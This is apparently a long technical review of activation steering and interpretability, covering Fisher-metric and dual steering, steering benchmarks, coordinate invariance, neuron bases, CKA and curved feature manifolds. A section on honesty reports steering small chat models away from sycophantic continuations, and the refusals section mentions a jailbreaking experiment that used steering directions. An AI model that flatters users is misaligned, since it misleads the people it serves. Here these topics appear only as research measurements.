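Suppose the tokens A, B and C have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model gives each a probability of one third. The average vector is (0, 1/3), and H is diagonal with entries 2/3 and 2/9. Let the concept direction be q = (1, 1), which is C's vector minus B's. The concept score is then the log-odds of C against B and does not involve A.

At the final layer, the ordinary step that raises the score by 1 is (0.5, 0.5), with a predicted KL divergence of ½(2/3 × 0.25 + 2/9 × 0.25) = 0.111 nats. The Fisher step is proportional to H⁻¹q = (1.5, 4.5). Scaled to the same change in score, it is (0.25, 0.75), with a predicted KL divergence of 0.083 nats. It moves further along the second coordinate, where the same movement changes the output distribution less. The table also shows the result of taking many tiny Fisher steps and recomputing H after each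 one.

| Method | Total step | Predicted KL | Actual KL | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.111 | 0.097 | 42.2% | 15.5% | 42.2% |
| One Fisher step | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.083 | 0.082 | 30.7% | 18.6% | 50.6% |
| Many small Fisher steps | (0.31, 0.69) | 0.085 | 0.080 | 33.3% | 17.9% | 48.7% |

All three methods make C about 2.7 times as likely as B. The ordinary step also raises the unrelated token A from 33% to 42%. Many small Fisher steps leave A at 33% and only move probability from B to C.

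How much the ordinary step changes the output distribution also depends on the coordinates used for the activations. Suppose we steer at an earlier layer, and the later layers double the first coordinate and leave the second unchanged. The ordinary step now moves r by (0.8, 0.2) and changes the output distribution by 0.218 nats, almost twice as much as before. The Fisher step still moves r by (0.25, 0.75) and changes the distribution by 0.083 nats.

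As with weights, damping brings back some dependence on the coordinates. Picozzi rewrote the activations of a 410-million-parameter model in other coordinates and added the same kind of damping in those coordinates. The resulting direction typically differed from the original by more than the original's length.

The Fisher step can reduce the predicted KL divergence only by a limited factor. If the largest eigenvalue of G is κ times the smallest, the predicted divergence for the ordinary step is at most (κ + 1)²/(4κ) times that for the Fisher step. In the first example κ is 3, so the limit is 1.33, and the example reaches it.

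### Why a probe is not a direction to add

A linear probe is a vector β trained to read a concept from activations, and a common way to steer a model is to add β to its activations. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that this confuses two kinds of vector. A probe turns an activation into a score, as a price list turns a basket of goods into a total, so adding β to an activation is like adding prices to quantities.

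They instead add the probe to a second set of coordinates, the dual coordinates φ. The dual coordinates of a prediction are the average token vector w̄ under that prediction. In the three-token example, φ starts at (0, 0.33). If the token vectors vary in every direction, r and φ determine each other, so either one describes the prediction.

A straight line in one set of coordinates is usually curved in the other, and the two lines have different meanings. Suppose one prompt gives "Paris" a probability of 80%, "Berlin" 1% and "the" 19%, and another prompt swaps the first two. Halfway between the two values of r, the model averages the logits. "The" rises to 52%, and the two cities get 24% each. Halfway between the two values of φ, the model averages the probabilities, so each city gets 40.5% and "the" stays at 19%. (With a full vocabulary, a model usually can't produce the exact average, and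 the midpoint is the closest prediction it can make.)

Park and colleagues compare the first kind of interpolation to AND, because it favours outputs that suit both prompts, and the second to OR. In an image model, the AND midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" favoured pictures of a black-and-white dog.

Dual steering moves φ to φ + tβ. A small step e in r changes φ by He, so the method repeatedly solves He = εβ for e, where ε is small. The solution, e = εH⁻¹β, is the Fisher step. Many small Fisher steps therefore follow the dual path, and in the example they take φ from (0, 0.33) to (0.15, 0.49).

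Park and colleagues prove that any prediction that has the smallest KL divergence from the original, among all predictions with a given concept score, lies on this path. The divergence is KL(old ‖ new), and the result holds for large changes as well as small ones.

A small total change does not by itself guarantee that unrelated concepts are safe. For that, the theorem needs the prediction to factorise. Take the prompt "He is my" and the concept of gender. The words "father" and "mother" form a pair, as do "uncle" and "aunt", while "friend" is neutral. If "father" is nine times as likely as "mother", factorisation requires "uncle" to be nine times as likely as "aunt". The divergence then splits into two parts:

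KL(old ‖ new) = m × KL for the concept + KL for everything else

Here m is the total probability of the paired words before steering. Fixing the concept score fixes the first part, so minimizing the total also minimizes the change in everything else. If the KL divergence ran in the opposite direction, m would be the probability of the paired words after steering, and one could reduce the first part by moving probability onto neutral words like "friend". Park and colleagues use this difference to explain why ordinary steering tends to leak probability to unrelated words.

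Real predictions factorise only approximately. The proof also assumes that the probe gives the right concept probability for every activation with the chosen score, which Park and colleagues call a stringent requirement. A probe trained on a limited set of prompts may not meet it far from those prompts.

They tested the method on the language model Gemma-3-4B, with concepts such as verb forms and English versus French, and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches pictures to text. Dual steering preserved unrelated predictions better than ordinary steering on all three of their measures: the total probability of the paired words, the KL divergence for everything else, and the ranking of the alternatives. When they steered from "maintain" to "maintains" in a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and", ordinary steering moved much of the probability to the word "to" along the way. When they steered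 "a photo of one cat" towards dogs, ordinary steering temporarily made a picture of a cat with a dog the top match.

Ordinary steering also kept the off-target KL divergence low for several concepts when the direction was the difference between two average activations, although the ranking of alternatives could still shift. A low divergence is more likely when nearly all the probability is already on paired words, because it is then less likely to move to other words.

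Dual steering can also fail. If the model's only plausible predictions are "father" and "uncle", H contains no variation between male and female words, so He = εβ may have no solution. Damping avoids this by first moving the model towards a more varied prediction. Park and colleagues steer only the final activation and leave earlier layers, where people usually steer, to future work.

### Steering at earlier layers

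*FishBack* extends the method to earlier layers by using G in place of H. Its tests cover three changes to English verbs: "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". They compare methods at the same concept probability (30%, 50%, 70% or 90%), which is the share of the verbs' probability that goes to the new form.

GPT-2 Small is small enough for G to be computed exactly. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, *FishBack* used about 1,000 likely tokens, kept 50 directions of G and held J fixed during steering. For each alternative, the table gives the median ratio of its off-target KL divergence to that of *FishBack*, and the share of cases in which *FishBack* did better. The results for the two larger models are for early and middle layers.

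| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA: difference between average activations | 1.42 (68.7%) | 2.22 (69.0%) | 1.77 (71.3%) |
| ActAdd: difference between two prompts | 6.52 (93.9%) | 3.50 (84.5%) | 2.93 (85.0%) |
| ITI: directions from probes | 2.01 (80.1%) | 3.08 (77.9%) | 3.61 (87.6%) |
| ReFT: a learned intervention | 2.67 (87.2%) | 2.20 (71.1%) | 1.93 (70.3%) |
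| Representation Surgery: a fitted linear map | 1.97 (81.0%) | 2.75 (76.6%) | 2.11 (74.5%) |
| Same procedure without the Fisher correction | 1.30 (80.1%) | 1.79 (70.3%) | 2.45 (86.7%) |
| Best of the five other methods in each case | 1.25 (63.5%) | 1.64 (64.3%) | 1.49 (66.9%) |

The median improvement of *FishBack* over individual methods was 1.4- to 6.5-fold in GPT-2 and 1.8- to 3.6-fold in the larger models. The improvement was far from uniform, and CAA did better than *FishBack* in about three cases out of ten. The row without the Fisher correction is the most informative, because that version keeps the same concept direction and removes only the part of the step that comes from G. In GPT-2, *FishBack* improves on this version by less than it improves on any of the five other methods, but the improvement is still clear.

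Another comparison shows that the Jacobian J matters. Using the final layer's matrix H at an earlier layer, without J, gave 1.35 to 2.72 times the off-target divergence of G in GPT-2 and 1.41 to 3.56 times in Qwen. At three of the four layers tested in GPT-2, this was worse than using no metric. Too few Llama cases reached every target to support a firm conclusion.

These comparisons leave out cases where either method failed to reach the target. At GPT-2's layer 3, ActAdd reached only 12.7% of its targets, so its ratio there is based on an unusual minority of cases. In Qwen, *FishBack* reached 68–75% of targets at the three layers tested, while the uncorrected version reached 23–36%. The 2.45-fold improvement in Qwen therefore comes only from cases where both versions reached the target.

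The measure of side effects also misses any overall shift of probability between verbs and other words, because it uses only the tokens outside the set of verbs and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. In the three-token example, A is the only token outside the pair, so its rescaled probability is always 100%. The measure would therefore be zero for every method, including the ordinary step that raised A from 33% to 42%.

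The paper's justification is that the concept tokens have only a small share of the probability. But it only uses prompts where the three most likely tokens are forms of the chosen verbs and together have at least 70% of the probability. The reported ratios therefore describe changes among tokens that start with at most 30% of the probability. Park and colleagues' measures do include probability that moves from the paired words to other tokens.

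That selection rule also makes the concepts unusually easy. Fewer than 1% of the scanned passages provided a suitable prompt. In those that did, the model's main candidates for the next token were already forms of a verb, and a single token showed whether steering had worked.

### Why does the advantage disappear in late layers?

In Llama and Qwen, the benefit of the Fisher correction was no longer significant in most comparisons about three-quarters of the way through the network. Of 18 comparisons with other methods at that depth, one remained significant in Llama and two in Qwen. There was no such decline in GPT-2, where all 18 comparisons at layer 11 were significant.

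*FishBack* attributes the decline to a flatter metric, meaning that the eigenvalues of G are closer together. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest falls from about 12,000 at Llama's early layer to 3,900 at its late one, and from 120,000 to 2,900 in Qwen. But by the formula for the maximum saving, a ratio of 2,900 still allows a 725-fold improvement, so this much flattening can't explain why the observed improvement is close to nothing.

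The actual improvement also depends on how the concept direction is spread across the eigenvectors of G. In the late layers, a rough measure of this had a rank correlation with the improvement of 0.50 in Llama and 0.62 in Qwen. In GPT-2's layer 11 the correlation was −0.41, which the paper does not explain.

Another possible explanation for why *FishBack* loses its advantage in the late layers is that it doesn't apply the optimal step from its own formula. That step can make very slow progress on the concept, so the method instead fixes the angle between the step and q, at 60° in the larger models, and uses G only to choose which way to turn. In those models, the formula's own step was typically only 40–47° from q in the early and middle layers and 30–35° in the late ones. The method therefore turns too far, especially in the late layers.

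Turning the step too far from q can change the output distribution more than necessary. In the three-token example, the Fisher step is 27° from q. A step at 60° on the same side has a predicted KL divergence of 0.252 nats for the same change in score, more than twice that of the ordinary step. Running the unmodified step in the late layers would show whether turning too far explains the result. The reason for the modification hardly applies in those layers, because a step only 30–35° from q already makes good progress on the concept.

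Picozzi's results make this explanation more plausible. With the usual damped step, which was not set to a fixed angle, the advantage over ordinary steering shrank in late layers but remained large. It averaged 11.8-fold a quarter of the way through the network, 11.1-fold halfway and 6.6-fold at three-quarters. However, Picozzi's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the steps were smaller, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

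### Does the predicted cost match the measured cost?

Picozzi's 99 measurements showed that the formula ½ dᵀG d is almost exact for very small changes. Picozzi then tested a more useful prediction of how much more KL divergence an ordinary step causes than a Fisher step with the same effect. The prediction uses G, q and the damping, all computed before steering, and has no fitted parameters. Across 3,515 comparisons in 11 models, the median ratio of the Fisher step's measured advantage to its predicted advantage was 0.967.

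The predictions became less accurate as the steps grew. Averaged over models, the measured advantage was 92% of the predicted one for the smallest of three step sizes, 86% for the middle one and 76% for the largest. In the three-token example, the advantage is likewise smaller than predicted, 1.18-fold rather than 1.33-fold, because changing the model's prediction also changes H.

For larger changes, one can recompute G after every small step. Picozzi did this for 216 prompts, raising the concept score by up to 0.4 nats. On average, the Fisher paths accumulated 11 to 127 times less KL divergence than the ordinary paths, depending on the model, the objective and the size of the change. This total is the sum of the divergences between each prediction and the next, which the method minimises at each step, not the divergence between the original prediction and the final one.

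The metric can also predict the effect of removing a feature. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, many of which people can interpret. Picozzi removed features 303 times at one layer of a 410-million-parameter model and measured the change in the next-token distribution. The metric's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured changes, compared with 0.896 for predictions based only on how active the feature was. Researchers do remove features in practice, so this is a realistic test, but a rank correlation measures only how well the predictions order the effects.

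The size of the total change a feature causes in the output doesn't show what the feature does. Picozzi tested two ways to predict a feature's effect on chosen tokens. One was a score based on the Fisher metric, and the other was attribution patching, which multiplies the feature's contribution to the activation by the gradient of the outcome. The Fisher score better predicted what share of the total change fell on those tokens, with a correlation of 0.935 against 0.506, but attribution patching better predicted the size of the effect on them, with 0.987 against 0.525. Someone looking for features that strongly affect refusal would therefore start with attribution patching, and could then use the Fisher metric to find which of those features have few other effects.

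### Honesty

Picozzi's tests of sycophancy and truthfulness come closest to a safety application. They steered two small chat models, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, to change the log-odds of an honest continuation against a flattering one, or of a true statement about a capital city against a false one. When both methods changed these log-odds by the same average amount, Fisher steering changed predictions on unrelated prompts much less than ordinary gradient steering did. Measured by KL divergence, this side effect was 8 to 74 times smaller for sycophancy and 30 to 190 times smaller for capital cities.

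These differences are large, but the researcher supplied both continuations. The test therefore measures which continuation the model assigns a higher probability, not whether the model flatters people or makes false statements in its own answers. A check with 20 multiple-choice questions found no difference between Fisher and ordinary steering. With so few questions, it could not detect a change smaller than five percentage points, so it does not rule out the benefit.

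These tests also computed a separate step for every prompt, which requires knowing the desired and undesired continuations in advance. In another experiment, Picozzi learned a single step from four prompts and applied it unchanged to eight new ones. To limit side effects, the method averaged G over four reference prompts. The average effect on the new prompts was in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of model, objective and step size. When this method and ordinary steering had the same effect on the original four prompts, the KL divergence over whole reference texts was about three to six times lower with this method.

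This is useful evidence that a step chosen from next-token predictions can also limit changes further into a text. But the reference texts followed the same four prompts that the method used to compute G, so they were not an independent test of side effects. The changes were also small. The largest requested change in log-odds was 0.2, which would move a probability from 50% to 55%. The smallest average effect on new prompts was about 0.013, which would move a probability from 50% to 50.3%.

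### Refusals and long answers

None of these three studies tests refusals, which Picozzi mentions only as a possible use. They also don't evaluate the content of long answers that a steered model writes.

The next-token metric could be especially misleading for a refusal, because refusing and complying can both begin with "I". If the model assigns that first word a probability of 99.9%, H and G are close to zero. Steering that remains active for the rest of the answer can then change behaviour greatly even though the metric predicts almost no effect. One could instead sum the metric over every token of the answer, but the result would depend on which answers one chose.

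A better metric also can't correct a poor concept direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that CAA is unreliable mainly because the differences between positive and negative training examples point in inconsistent directions. The Fisher formula takes q as given, so if q represents the wrong concept, the formula gives an efficient way to change that concept instead of the intended one.

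The closest related test of dangerous requests uses a Hessian instead of the Fisher metric. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) computed the Hessian of a behavioural loss with respect to the steering vector, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Steering along the directions of highest curvature moved behaviour the wrong way on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the condition. The lower figure is close to the 50% expected from an irrelevant direction. In a jailbreaking experiment, steering either way along these directions disrupted the model's behaviour.

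This agrees with the Fisher formula, which avoids, where possible, directions that change the next-token distribution a lot. It doesn't test the formula, because the Hessian measures the curvature of one behavioural loss, while G measures change in the whole next-token distribution. A direction could have high curvature under one and not the other.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) offers a more direct way to test whether lower KL divergence means fewer harmful side effects. It steers one behaviour at a time and measures how strongly every other behaviour changes in the generated text, using only steering strengths at which the text remains coherent. Making the same measurements on Fisher and ordinary steering, matched for their effect on refusals, would show whether the Fisher step changes fewer other behaviours and whether the remaining changes are ones that matter,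 such as refusing harmless requests.

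## Which descriptions of activation geometry lack behavioural meaning?

Researchers often describe the geometry of a network's activations by saying, for example, that two vectors point in similar directions, that a set of points forms clusters, or that the activations for the days of the week lie on a circle. Unlike the pullback metric, these descriptions ignore what later layers do with the activations. Some still predict a model's outputs well. Others change when the same network is written in different coordinates, or describe parts of the activation that don't affect the output.

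### The reparameterisation argument

Suppose a layer produces the activation (1, 0) for one input and (0, 1) for another. Their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, is 0. Multiplying every activation by the matrix M with rows (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.436) turns these two into (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.436), whose cosine similarity is 0.9. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, replacing W with WM⁻¹ cancels the change, and every output stays the same.

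For example, suppose the next layer computes three times the first coordinate minus the second, which gives 3 and −1 for the two inputs. After the rewriting, the layer's weights are 3 and −8.49, and it still gives 3 for the first input and 2.7 − 3.7 = −1 for the second. The distance between the activations has fallen from 1.41 to 0.45, but the network's outputs for both inputs are unchanged.

Picozzi tested this on language models by applying random stretches to their activations and compensating for them in later layers. The models' activations then scored as steadily less similar, while their output distributions agreed as closely as before.

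The argument proves that outputs alone don't determine the angles between activations, but not that training sets those angles arbitrarily. If training did, we wouldn't expect unrelated models to have similar patterns of distances between activations, and they often do. Picozzi compared the cosine distances in two language models with the geometry of a vision model trained without any text. The rank correlation was 0.39, and 84% of the association remained after controlling for how often words occur together. Something about the data and training evidently favours some geometries over others.

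### Which changes can a real network undo?

A rewritten network may also need a different architecture, which limits where the argument applies. Many language models use RMS normalisation, which divides an activation by its root-mean-square size before a layer uses it. The matrix M leaves the length of (1, 0) at 1 but shrinks (1, −1) from 1.41 to 0.45. Normalisation would therefore divide the two vectors by the wrong relative amounts, and no change to the next weight matrix could correct this for every input.

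Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling avoid the problem, because they change all lengths by the same factor. They also leave every cosine unchanged. In a model with RMS normalisation, the argument therefore doesn't make cosines arbitrary in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. (This treats the learned scale factors that usually follow normalisation as part of the next weight matrix.)

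Attention allows much more freedom to change activations without changing behaviour. Each attention head computes a weighted average of value vectors, one for each token, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Both steps are linear, so one can apply any invertible linear map to the value vectors and cancel it in the output matrix. This can change the cosine between two value vectors, so a cosine of 0.9 is not by itself reliable evidence about behaviour.

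The neurons of an MLP allow far less mixing, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. With ReLU units, one can reorder the neurons or multiply each by its own positive constant, but one can't generally blend two neurons and then separate them again. Rescaling a neuron can still change the cosine between two activation vectors. For example, (1, 3) and (3, 1) have a cosine of 0.6, but multiplying the first neuron by 10 gives (10, 3) and (30, 1), which have a cosine of 0.97.

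| Place in the network | Linear maps that later weights can undo | Effect on cosines |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMS normalisation | Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | None |
| Value vectors in an attention head | Any invertible map | Can change greatly |
| ReLU neurons in an MLP | Reordering, and positive rescaling of each neuron | Can change through rescaling |

### Does training favour particular coordinates?

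Individual neurons are the obvious candidates for meaningful coordinates because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Work from 2026 has weakened the view, which most interpretability researchers held for years, that neurons are of little use as coordinates. They held it because they thought networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by mixing unrelated concepts in each one, an idea called superposition.

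Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these sides in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, but presents this as a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes.

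In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by what they add to the output instead of by the texts that activate them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" both when a prompt asks about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote one of the Gospels, though the two prompts have little in common. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved the neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

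*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, studied a 35-billion-parameter model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A description in terms of neurons can therefore be sparse and still be very long.

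These results support assigning meaning to individual neurons, but not to the angles between lists of neuron activations, because rescaling neurons individually changes those angles. The neurons also don't provide ordinary coordinates for the residual stream. Each MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream, which makes that vector a favoured direction. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 of these neurons, but its residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so most of the vectors must overlap with others.

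Different training runs also use different directions. Henry (2026), in *The Weights Already Know*, trained small classifiers and found that the activation directions of two runs overlapped no more than chance would predict. Fitting a rotation between the runs raised the overlap in early layers to 0.99 on held-out data. This suggests that runs can share angles and distances even when they share no individual directions. Some of the match probably comes from the inputs, because two wide random layers also preserve much of the geometry of their inputs. Comparing untrained networks in the same way would show how much training adds.

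### Cosine similarity and distance

People usually read a high cosine as a sign that a model treats two inputs as similar. The outputs can contradict this even where nothing can change the cosine. Suppose a model calculates the log-odds of an answer as five times the second coordinate of its activation:

| Pair of activations | Cosine | Distance | Probabilities of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 0.98 | 2 | 99.3% and 0.7% |
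| (10, 1) and (−10, 1) | −0.98 | 20 | 99.3% and 99.3% |

All the activations have the same length, so normalising them doesn't affect the comparison. The large first coordinate determines the cosine and the distance but has no effect on the answer.

Angles can also reflect how a model fits many vectors into a small space. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text. Vectors for nearby counts were similar, but the cosine became negative for counts further apart and positive again for counts further apart still. The paper shows that this ripple appears when vectors with a simple pattern of similarity are fitted into fewer dimensions. A positive cosine between two distant counts may therefore be a side effect of using fewer dimensions.

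A similar problem affects dot products between features, which researchers use to estimate how strongly one feature acts on another. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) discusses large connections between features that never interact on real data. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. A researcher who doesn't check which features occur together could infer a mechanism from these connections that the model doesn't use.

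Dot products have a direct role in a transformer's attention heads, which compare tokens by the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the representation of the current character count so that it aligns with the line width at a particular offset, which makes the dot product large when the line is nearly full. The relevant angle is the one between the vectors after the head has applied its matrices, and it can be very different from the angle between the original activations.

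### Principal components and clusters

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most. The next layer can give a large weight to a direction with little variance, or no weight to one with a lot, so the leading components aren't necessarily the variables the model relies on, although people often assume they are. Suppose two independent neurons have variances of 4 and 1, so the first accounts for 80% of the total. Multiplying the second neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged but raises that neuron's variance to 100. The leading component then follows the second neuron and accounts for 96% of the variance.

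Clusters have the same weakness, because most clustering methods start from distances. A clear separation between French and English activations shows that the language is easy to identify from them, but not that the gap between the clusters determines which language the model writes.

The character-counting study is a good example of the further evidence needed to show that a geometric description has behavioural meaning. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six components captured 95% of the variance among the averages. They then removed this six-dimensional counting subspace from the activations and, in a separate control, removed a random subspace of the same size. Removing the counting subspace had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a line break.

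That last detail matters because the control isn't fully matched. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random six-dimensional subspace contains only 0.15% of the variance on average, so removing it is a much smaller change. But if the size of the change fully explained the result, the model should also have become worse at predicting other tokens. The researchers also warn that, in general, a subspace found this way can hold many unrelated features, though they consider the risk smaller here because the counting subspace is active on almost every token.

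### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of activations is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 however much it twists. The activations that represent character counts lie near such a curve, but it spans about six dimensions of the activation space.

Smooth invertible maps leave the true intrinsic dimension unchanged, so the reparameterisation argument does not affect it. They can still change estimates from a finite sample, which usually depend on distances to neighbouring points, because stretching some directions can hide or reveal a small source of variation.

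A bigger problem is that intrinsic dimension doesn't show which variation affects the output. If activations vary independently in five directions, their intrinsic dimension is 5 regardless of which direction the output depends on, or whether it depends on any of them. A low dimension can come from a simple rule, a narrow set of test inputs or a layer that has discarded useful information.

Henry found that in all 240 networks that learned to sort inputs into C classes, the first layer had exactly C − 1 significant dimensions, the same number that the class centres span. This is strong evidence that the number of dimensions reflects the task the network was trained on. But because the count was C − 1 in every successful network, it can't explain why one generalises better than another.

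The Fisher matrix can be used to count the directions that affect the output, but the count depends on how large an effect must be to be included. Picozzi measured the matrix's eigenvalues at the output in suitably standardised coordinates and found that they fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, from about the second to the eightieth. If the eigenvalue at rank k were exactly 1/k for the first 80 directions, the effective dimension would be about 21 with damping of 0.1 and about 59 with damping of 0.01.

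### CKA and other similarity scores

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the activations of two networks on the same inputs. Its common linear form subtracts each network's average activation, tabulates the dot products between that network's activations for every pair of inputs, and calculates the cosine between the two networks' tables. A score of 1 means that the tables are proportional. People often describe networks with a high score as having learned similar representations.

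Rotating or uniformly scaling activations doesn't change CKA, so it suits the residual stream better than comparing coordinates directly, but stretching a single direction does change it. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and a copy of the network multiplies one neuron's activation by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10. The two networks behave identically, but the CKA between the original layer and its copy is only 0.20.

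CKA can be raised just as easily without changing either network's outputs. Suppose two networks each have one neuron of variance 1, and the two neurons are uncorrelated, so their CKA is 0. If each network gains a neuron that records the length of the input, with variance 100 and no outgoing weight, CKA rises to 0.9999 and the outputs stay the same. Moving one input's activations far enough from the others in both networks, along a direction that doesn't affect their outputs, also pushes CKA towards 1.

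These are deliberate constructions, and ordinary training may not produce anything so extreme. But a few high-variance directions can also dominate CKA in real networks, so it helps to report how the score changes when those directions are removed, and to compare the networks' outputs. Outputs alone are not enough for comparing representations, since Nielsen and colleagues' student networks matched their teacher's accuracy but lost its readable attributes.

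### Curved feature manifolds

Some concepts appear in activations as curves or surfaces, known as feature manifolds. In language models, days and months form loops, while ages and letters form open curves. Researchers usually claim that a model uses the curve to represent the concept, so moving an activation along the curve should change the output in an orderly way. Several studies have tested this behavioural prediction.

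In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve through the average output distributions, using the square roots of the probabilities as coordinates, as in the Fisher-Rao distance. To steer from one answer to another, they replaced the activation with points along the activation curve or along a straight line.

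The table shows how closely distances between activations matched distances along the output curve, and how far each kind of steering moved the outputs away from that curve. This deviation is measured as a Bhattacharyya distance, so lower is better.

| Concept | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation, curved steering | Deviation, straight steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
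| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations are less impressive than they look, because random points would also produce high ones. The researchers supplied the order of the values and then added up distances along each curve. If the activations for 100 ages were random points in 64 dimensions, neighbouring ages would all be about the same distance apart, so the distance along the curve would grow steadily with the difference in age. The same would happen for random outputs, so the two sets of distances would have a correlation close to 1. Correlations between straight-line distances aren't inflated in this way.

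The steering results are much better evidence. Moving along the curve shifted probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while moving in a straight line made it jump between non-adjacent days. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens became more likely than any single answer. On average, curved steering kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to natural ones than straight steering did. It also worked on a 5-by-5 grid of arbitrary words that the model learned from the prompt, where moving along one dimension of the fitted surface hardly changed the position along the other.

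Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They searched for activations that would make the output follow its own curve, without constraining the search to stay near the activation curve. The resulting paths resembled the activation curve more than straight lines did. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, the paths for months scored 0.75, compared with 0.32 for a straight line. The match for ages was far from exact, at 0.47 compared with 0.24.

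Two features of the design limit what can be concluded. The experiments used layer 28 of 32, where the model may have mostly computed its answer, so a close match with the outputs is less surprising than it would be in an early layer. The fitted curve also passes through the average activation for each intermediate answer, so part of its advantage could come from reaching those averages in the right order rather than from its smooth shape. Steering in short straight lines from one average to the next would distinguish these explanations.

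In Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a small model predicts images of a car in a valley, and its activations for different car positions form a curve. Moving along the curve makes the car move smoothly across the hill, while a straight path produces garbled images or makes the car jump. Wurgaft and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the activation and output geometries in this experiment, but this is close to circular because they calculated the "output" probabilities for the car's position from distances between activations. The images are better evidence because they come from the model's own decoder.

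Gurnee and colleagues tested the character-counting curve with less room for circularity, because they used it to predict a separate decision, whether the model starts a new line. In a prompt with 42 characters on its last line, they replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for other counts, at two tokens and three early layers. Replacing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change the model's decision. They also found character sequences that disrupt the attention heads involved, which confirms a prediction of the proposed mechanism using ordinary text.

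It is unclear how widely models use such curves. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the line-breaking setup in other models and finds that size alone doesn't determine how well a model does the task. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* points out that the geometry of activations need not match the geometry of behaviour. Wurgaft and colleagues have tested only simple concepts and single-token answers. They leave refusal and sycophancy to future work, and nobody knows whether either forms a curve.

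### When probes and patches mislead

The character count also shows why an accurate probe isn't enough to establish how a model represents something. A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, yet the model's representations of the count lay on a curve rather than a straight line.

A linear probe can recover a variable perfectly from a coordinate that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose a model represents a count c as a point on a spiral, (cos c, sin c, 0.1c). Multiplying the last coordinate by 10 recovers c exactly. But if later layers use only the first two coordinates, changing the last one changes the probe's estimate of the count without changing the output.

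Patching a direction from one input into another can also cause the opposite error, where the output changes in a way that seems to confirm the wrong explanation. Suppose a concept has the value −1 or 1. The first coordinate of the activation equals the concept, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate strongly affects the output, but is 0 on every real input. Patching the direction (1, 1) from an input where the concept is 1 into one where it is −1 changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0.

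One coordinate has the information and the other has the effect, and they are connected only because the researcher patched them together. This makes it look as if the direction (1, 1) stores the concept and the model uses it, although patching either coordinate alone would do nothing. The activation (0, 1) also never occurs naturally, a warning sign that researchers can check for in a real model.

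Steering vectors often fail to change behaviour consistently. *FishBack* cites audits in which the effect of steering varies between inputs and sometimes reverses. An average can hide this. If a vector raises the log-odds of the intended behaviour by 2 on 70% of prompts and lowers them by 1 on the rest, its average effect is still an increase of 1.1. A direction between two average activations can be computed for any pair of datasets, so researchers have to show that moving along it has a consistent effect.

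### Four tests of behavioural meaning

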